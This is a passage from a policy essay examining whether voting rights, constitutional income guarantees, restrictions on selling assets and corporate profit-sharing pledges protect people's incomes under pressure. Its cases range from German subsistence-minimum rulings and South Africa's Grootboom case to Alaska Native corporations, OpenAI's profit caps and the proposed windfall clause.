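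Suppose a revolution would be worth $400 a year to each poor person, but the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten. The rich offer each of them $1,000 a year but will pay only in years when the poor could revolt, so the offer is worth $100 a year on average and the poor would do better to revolt. Giving the poor the vote lets them tax the rich every year, which makes the offer believable.

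The model implies that if the poor could threaten a revolt every second year, they would accept the same promise without getting the vote, because it would be worth $500 a year on average. Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues tested this implication in 2018 using the local assemblies that Russia set up in the 1860s. Peasants received fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often, as the model predicts.

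Other studies support the link between unrest and reform. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that between 1820 and 1938, European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe. Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas close to the English farm riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. These studies are persuasive evidence that fear of unrest was one cause of reform, but it was not the only one. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of Britain's elite wanted more voters so that politicians would spend less on favours and more on sewers and clean water. Von Knebel's review, by contrast, finds more evidence that rulers needed mass armies and educated workers.

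All this research is about giving people the vote for the first time. The American South shows what happens to people when they lose it.

Black men in the South gained the vote after the Civil War. Between 1890 and 1908, southern states took it from most of them through poll taxes, literacy tests and similar rules. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Suresh Naidu compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found that these rules cut the number of teachers per child in black schools by 10 to 23 per cent, with no significant reduction in white schools.

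Landowners still needed black workers to grow their cotton, so being needed did not protect those workers' votes or their children's schools. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the literacy tests that had kept many black southerners from voting, states sent more money to counties with larger black populations, according to Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington. This is some of the best evidence that voting rights affect government spending independently of economic usefulness, because people's usefulness changed much less than their right to vote.

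It offers limited comfort, because people with power did take away the right to vote. They took it from a minority in the country as a whole, using violence, and the federal government let them. Taking the vote from nearly everybody would be much harder, at least while soldiers and police officers had to enforce it.

### Cases that could decide the dispute

Guyana is worth watching because, like Norway, it had elections before it had oil, but it is much smaller and poorer. It began producing oil in December 2019 and now pumps roughly one barrel per person per day. In late 2024, less than a year before an election, the government began giving every adult citizen a single payment worth about $480. If Guyanese voters secured a regular payment that kept its value between elections, while the government relied on them less for tax, that would be good evidence that votes can get people paid even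 when the government does not need their work. If payments appeared only before elections, or only for supporters of the ruling party, the pessimists' case would be stronger.

The Gulf monarchies could provide a test of whether rulers pay benefits because they fear revolt. Several are buying large numbers of AI chips, and they may also automate policing and the work that migrants do now. If citizens' benefits held up after rulers stopped depending on people to keep order, habit, religion or family ties would have to matter more than the threat of revolt. Researchers would have to allow for oil prices, since benefits also fall when governments run short of money.

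In rich democracies, the clearest evidence would be how governments treat an income floor during a budget crisis once most of their revenue comes from taxing machines instead of wages. Alaska shows that a cut alone would prove little, because governments that need their workers also cut payments when money is short. Researchers would need to compare governments that had lost similar amounts of revenue. If those that relied on machine taxes cut their floors further than those that still taxed wages, even where elections remained free, the pessimists would be right that votes are not enough.

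## Do legal protections of income and property hold under pressure?

Alaskans lost most of their dividend through ordinary budget decisions because the state's constitution did not guarantee it. Stronger protections include a constitutional right to a minimum income, assets that a government gives people to own, and a company's promise to share its profits. Governments, buyers and investors have had strong reasons to get around all three.

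### Germany's right to a subsistence minimum

In February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2010) held that everyone in need has a right to the means for physical existence and for a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life. The constitution doesn't mention a minimum income. The court derived the right from Article 1, which declares human dignity inviolable, in combination with Article 20, which makes the country a social state. *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World* describes the ruling as possibly the first in which a constitutional court framed a right to state benefits.

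Germany's constitutional right to a basic living standard is unusually hard to remove, because the constitution forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. The Federal Constitutional Court also ruled that parliament must pass a law giving each person a claim to a specific benefit. The court held that charity or annual budget funding is not enough, since nobody can sue on the basis of either.

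Parliament still decides how much to pay, and whether to provide cash, goods or services. It has less freedom when setting support for food and shelter than for social participation. Judges will reject an amount only if it is "evidently insufficient", but they examine the calculation closely. Parliament must use reliable figures to assess all necessary spending, publish its method, justify any departure from it, and respond promptly when prices rise.

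The court rejected the benefit because of how it was calculated, according to its summary, *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book of the Code* (2010). A single adult received €345 a month in 2005, which the court thought covered at least physical needs. Officials had started with what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, leaving out people on social assistance, and the court accepted that. But they then made deductions for furs and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any. They also cut the allowance for electricity by 15 per cent without evidence and left out education. They set the rate for young children at 60 per cent of the adult rate without working out what a child needs.

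The court gave parliament until the end of 2010 to recalculate. Parliament raised the payment for a single adult from €359 to €364, and in 2014 the court accepted the new calculation. The ruling forced the government to justify its figures but barely raised anyone's income.

Asylum seekers gained much more. Parliament had set their payments in 1993 and never raised them, although prices had since risen by more than 30 per cent. In 2012 the court found the payments evidently insufficient and set temporary rates roughly half as high again, to apply until parliament passed a new law. Asylum seekers could not vote and faced restrictions on working, so the court protected people the government neither needed nor feared. This is good evidence against the view that such people can never keep a guarantee, although the sums were small for a country as rich as Germany.

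Full automation would disrupt how the benefit is calculated, because the method relies on the spending of poor households that don't claim assistance. If most people lived on the benefit, the remaining households would mostly be owners of capital, and even the poorest fifth of them might be comfortable. The 2010 ruling requires benefits to reflect a society's stage of development, so parliament could not keep today's basket of goods forever. But parliament could choose a new method, and the judges would mainly check that it applied the method consistently.

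### Conditions on the minimum

A government can also cut a guaranteed payment by attaching conditions. German job centres, which run the country's basic benefit, used to withhold 30 per cent of it from people who refused a job or training, 60 per cent after a second refusal within a year, and all of it, including the money for rent, after a third. One trained warehouse clerk lost 30 per cent after telling an employer that he would rather work in sales. He lost 60 per cent after he failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job, and he sued.

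In *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019), the Constitutional Court allowed the 30 per cent cuts, provided that job centres could waive them in cases of extreme hardship and end them once the person cooperated. It rejected the larger cuts because the government had no convincing evidence that they helped people into work. The court added that the longer such rules have been in force, the less a government may rely on assumptions about their effects (Federal Constitutional Court, 2019).

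The court's one exception is that people who turn down a real job that would support them can lose the whole benefit, because they could meet their own needs. This reasoning would protect people better as jobs disappeared, because a condition has to help recipients overcome their need, and applying for work could not do that in an economy without jobs.

Parliament has since made the conditions stricter. Under rules that took effect on 1 July 2026, someone who refuses suitable work or training loses 30 per cent of the standard benefit for three months, according to the labour ministry's *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (2026). Previously, a first refusal reduced the benefit by 10 per cent for one month. Someone who refuses a specific job they could start immediately can lose the entire standard benefit for up to two months, while the job centre pays their rent directly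 to the landlord.

Missing appointments can now lead to a larger benefit cut than refusing work. A person who misses three in a row without good reason counts as unreachable and loses the standard benefit. If they still don't appear within a month, they lose everything, including rent. The law treats this as a failure to meet a condition for claiming, not as a sanction. *Neue Grundsicherung*, on the welfare rights news site Gegen-Hartz, argues that the court should look at the effect, because people who miss appointments still need money for food. According to a Federal Employment Agency leaflet, cuts last at least a month even if the person cooperates sooner, which appears to conflict with the 2019 ruling.

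The government expected the reform to save only €86 million in 2026, about a sixth of 1 per cent of the €52 billion Germany spends on the benefit each year, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. The Christian Democrats had campaigned against the benefit as costly and too lenient. About half of its 5.2 million recipients are not German citizens, so they cannot vote in national elections. A payment can therefore come under pressure even when the state can easily afford it.

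The new law also reduces the savings people may keep. Single claimants could previously keep up to €40,000 during their first year on the benefit. The limit now depends on age, from €5,000 for the youngest adults to €20,000 for the oldest. Such a rule would conflict with a policy of giving everyone capital, because people would have to spend their shares before they could claim the income floor.

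taz's *Grundsicherung löst Bürgergeld ab* (2026) reported that the Left party was considering a lawsuit against the reform, and JURIST's *Rights group says Germany social security bill undermines human rights* (2026) describes objections under international law. The federal government, any state government, or a quarter of the members of parliament can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law directly. A quarter is 158 members, and the Greens and the Left together have 149, according to Gegen-Hartz's *Neue Grundsicherung unter Verfassungsverdacht*. If none of them asks for a review, a recipient has to sue and work up through the social courts.

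That route is slow, but lower courts can help individuals in the meantime. In November 2026 a court in Kassel ruled in an urgent case that a job centre could not apply the new rent cap where the underlying local limit lacked a sound basis (Brock 2026, *Grundsicherung*). That month the Federal Social Court upheld a standard benefit of €446 after a man claimed it was too low, but ruled that officials may not flatly refuse to cover extra needs (Bertram 2026, *Bundessozialgericht*).

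Inflation may be the next test of these protections. The benefit for a single adult has been €563 since January 2024, and Bertram (2026), in *Grundsicherung*, asks whether another freeze would violate the constitution. A ruling against the freeze would show that the duty to keep benefits in line with prices can be enforced before a payment has lost a quarter of its value, as the asylum seekers' payment had.

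### A right to reasonable policy in South Africa

South Africa's constitution mentions housing explicitly, but its courts have given individuals less. In 1999 the authorities evicted Irene Grootboom and about 900 other people from private land near Cape Town and destroyed their shacks. The group moved to a sports field and sued for shelter.

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing, but requires the state only to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve this over time. In *The Government of the Republic of South Africa versus Irene Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court ruled that the national housing programme was unreasonable because it made no provision for people in desperate need. *Grootboom win a house of cards* (Mail & Guardian, 2012) explains that Grootboom still could not demand a house and could only ask the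 government to devise and carry out a reasonable programme.

Grootboom died in 2008, still without a house, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Grootboom dies homeless and penniless* (2008). Nicholson reported that the provincial government had given her community nearly 300 homes the month before, and that she was waiting for the next round. Her case still led the government to create an emergency housing programme in 2004. The same standard produced faster results in 2002, when the court ordered the government to let public hospitals prescribe a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. The drug was cheap and its maker had offered it free, so the government could hardly claim it lacked the resources.

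South African judges have been reluctant to define a "minimum core", a basic amount that the state owes everyone whatever its budget. Steven Majiedt, a Constitutional Court judge, discussed this deference in a lecture (Majiedt 2022). Their reluctance is understandable in a country that could not quickly build millions of homes. In an automated economy, however, limiting the state's duty to its "available resources" could create a large loophole. A government that declined to tax machines would have little revenue, however much the machines produced, and judges who defer on budgets might accept that as a reason for it to pay people less.

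Neither approach works if the government can weaken the court. In October 2010 Hungary's constitutional court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay. Within weeks, the governing party used its two-thirds majority to amend the constitution so that the court could no longer review most tax and budget laws. The government then told almost 3 million people with private pension accounts to transfer their savings to the state or stop earning state pension rights. About 97 per cent transferred their savings, and the state gained roughly $14 billion.

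### Native American land after 1887

Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, mostly in common. The Dawes Act of that year let the president divide reservations into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it. By 1934 Native Americans had only about 48 million acres left.

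Individual sales account for less than a third of this loss. After officials handed out the plots, the government declared the remaining land surplus and opened much of it to settlers. Tribes lost about 60 million acres this way, often at low prices and without real consent. Individual owners and their heirs lost about 27 million more.

Congress weakened the ban on sales before the 25 years were over. From 1902 heirs could sell inherited plots. From 1906 officials could give full title to anyone they considered "competent", and they later gave it to thousands of people who had not asked for it. Full title made the land taxable, so some owners lost it over unpaid taxes or debts. Others sold to white farmers and speculators. In Oklahoma, local courts appointed guardians for many Native owners, and some guardians stole the owners' property.

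The courts did not stop this. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued because an 1867 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to consent before the tribes gave up more land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could break the treaty. A limit on sales gave people little protection when the government wanted their land and judges would not intervene.

In 1934 Congress ended the policy and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. That kept land in Native hands, but plots passed to more heirs with each generation, until some had hundreds of owners who struggled to agree on how to use them. Economists Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard found that people made less use of plots that stayed in trust than of similar plots with full title.

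### Russia's privatisation vouchers

From October 1992, Russia's government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People had until mid-1994 to exchange it for shares in state companies or put it into an investment fund. They could also sell it for cash, and millions did. Inflation had destroyed their savings, and few could judge what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. Vouchers traded for roughly $4 to $20, and dealers, banks and company managers bought them in bulk.

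People who didn't sell often did little better. About 600 funds collected nearly a third of the vouchers, and many paid almost nothing or disappeared. At most companies, workers and managers could together buy 51 per cent of the voting shares on special terms, and managers often ended up in control. Some then issued new shares to themselves, moved profits to companies they owned, or deleted outside shareholders from the register. A minority of Russians did very well, such as those who got shares in the gas company Gazprom and kept them.

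Voucher sales also contributed little to some of the largest fortunes. At $20 each, the nearly 150 million vouchers were worth only about $3 billion in total. In 1995 and 1996 the government gave bankers large stakes in oil and metal companies as security for loans, through auctions the bankers helped run. One bank obtained 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for a loan of $159 million, and by 1997 the company was worth several billion dollars. A ban on selling vouchers would have left more shares with ordinary people but would not have prevented rigged auctions or theft by managers.

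### Alaska Native corporations

In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by giving 44 million acres and $962.5 million to 12 regional corporations and about 200 village ones. Roughly 80,000 Alaska Natives became shareholders, usually with 100 shares in each of their corporations. They could not sell their shares for 20 years, and creditors could not seize them.

As the deadline approached, Native leaders feared that outsiders would buy the shares and, with them, the land. They persuaded Congress to pass a law, signed in 1988, that keeps the ban in place unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation has lifted it, so outside investors have never been able to buy shares. The corporations still own most of the land, which covers about 12 per cent of the state.

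The ban kept ownership in Native hands but did not guarantee an income. Economist Steve Colt calculated that by 1993 the regional corporations had lost about 80 per cent of their original cash in direct business operations. Several survived partly because a temporary tax rule let them sell their losses to profitable companies, which used the losses to reduce their taxes. Some corporations now pay shareholders several thousand dollars a year, and others a few hundred. People born after 1971 own shares only if they inherit them, receive them as a gift, or get them from a corporation that has voted to issue more.

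The settlement also rested partly on force, since Congress extinguished Native claims to the rest of Alaska. But the later history is encouraging for Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal to stop people selling scarce resources. Congress shortened the Dawes Act's ban on sales but extended the one in Alaska, where the people it protected could defend it politically. Alaska Natives had the vote and a statewide organisation that lobbied for the extension, while many Native Americans in 1906 had neither.

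### OpenAI's cap on investors' profits

Companies can also promise to share their profits before they have any. OpenAI began as a charity and set up a business in 2019 to raise money. The charity controlled the business and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment for the first investors and less for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the charity.

The caps were generous and became harder to defend as OpenAI needed more money. OpenAI reportedly agreed to let them rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, enough to double them about every four years. In 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A $40 billion investment led by SoftBank would have shrunk to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

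OpenAI first planned to end the charity's control as well as the caps. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the charity would keep control. The restructuring that October removed the caps. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, and the stake was then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also appoints the company's directors and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

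Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The table is based on the assumption that the caps would have let investors and employees collect $1 trillion in total before the charity received anything. It excludes the possible extra shares and any future share issues that would dilute the foundation's stake.

| Total paid to all owners | Charity's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
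|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation does better than it would have under the caps if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but much worse if AI takes over most of the economy, which is when people without wages would most need the money. Even under the caps, nobody outside OpenAI had a right to a payment, and the charity would have decided how to spend its share.

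Investors removed this promise long before any of them had reached a cap. The attorneys general did not save the caps, but they got a better deal for the charity than OpenAI first offered, because they had a legal duty to protect the charity's assets and the power to go to court.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a similar promise for the whole industry in 2020. Under a "windfall clause", an AI company would sign a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits against the output of the whole world and offer this schedule as an illustration:

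| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Proportion given away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The most profitable companies today earn roughly 0.1 per cent of world output, so signing would cost them almost nothing. If world output were $120 trillion a year, a company earning 2 per cent of it would give away about $250 billion a year, or $31 for each person in the world. A company earning 20 per cent would give away about $8.2 trillion, or roughly $1,000 each. That is close to the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, though far below the American poverty line.

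O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies might sign the pledge to win goodwill from the public, governments and their own staff, and that a contract could make it enforceable. But a company that signed in 2020, when the pledge cost it little, could later save trillions by escaping it, and would by then have the money to fight in court. It could also move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. If it did pay, it could lose ground to a rival that kept and reinvested all its profits.

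A windfall clause therefore needs an enforcer who would lose money if the company didn't pay. If the contract named only "humanity" as the beneficiary, there might be no one with standing to sue. Naming a fund with its own trustees would help, but the trustees could still settle for less, as OpenAI's charity did. If individuals had a right to specific payments, the company would find it much harder to renegotiate quietly.

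### Could these protections restrain companies run by AI?

Some protections don't depend on a company's cooperation. If the law bars AI-run companies from buying homes, a land registry can refuse to record the sale. An order for such a company to pay compensation is weaker, because the court has to find assets it can seize. A pledge to share profits is weaker still, because the company's managers calculate the profit and, unless someone forces them to pay, decide whether to do so.

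Courts are also slow. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the US government in 1996 for keeping such poor records of income from Native Americans' trust land that it could not say what it owed them. The government did not settle until 2009, when it agreed to pay $3.4 billion. An AI-run company could move its money abroad in seconds, so claimants would need judges who could freeze its assets before a trial and banks that would carry out those orders.

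Cobell's case also shows why it matters who manages protected property. The land was safe from sale, but the trustee lost little by managing it badly, and the owners could not vote it out. Shareholders of Alaska Native corporations, by contrast, can replace their directors. A fund that held unsellable shares in AI companies for everyone could give its members the same power and also let any member sue for an unpaid dividend. Elections alone would be a poor safeguard if members relied on the companies' AI for advice on how to vote.

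An early test could come in Delaware. If the state creates companies managed by AI, one of them will eventually cause harm and lose a large lawsuit. If the victims promptly collect their money from the company or the people behind it, that would show that ordinary courts can control such firms while they are still small. If the company has no assets and nobody else has to pay, legislators would have reason to require large deposits before letting AI-run companies own anything important.

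Events in Alaska could show whether owners would keep a ban on sales that they have the power to lift. If AI companies offered Native shareholders many times what their land is worth today, and poorer shareholders still voted to keep the ban, protected owners could probably be left to decide for themselves. If they voted to sell, only a ban that owners could not lift would preserve their holdings.

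The conduct of OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general who supervise it is the main test of whether companies' promises hold. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but it also grows richer when the share price rises. A pledge backed by an outside enforcer would look much more reliable if the foundation blocked a very profitable decision to protect the public, or if the attorneys general sued the company for breaking its commitments and won. If the company instead persuaded them to relax its commitments each time keeping them became expensive, governments would do better to take their share through taxes or ownership.
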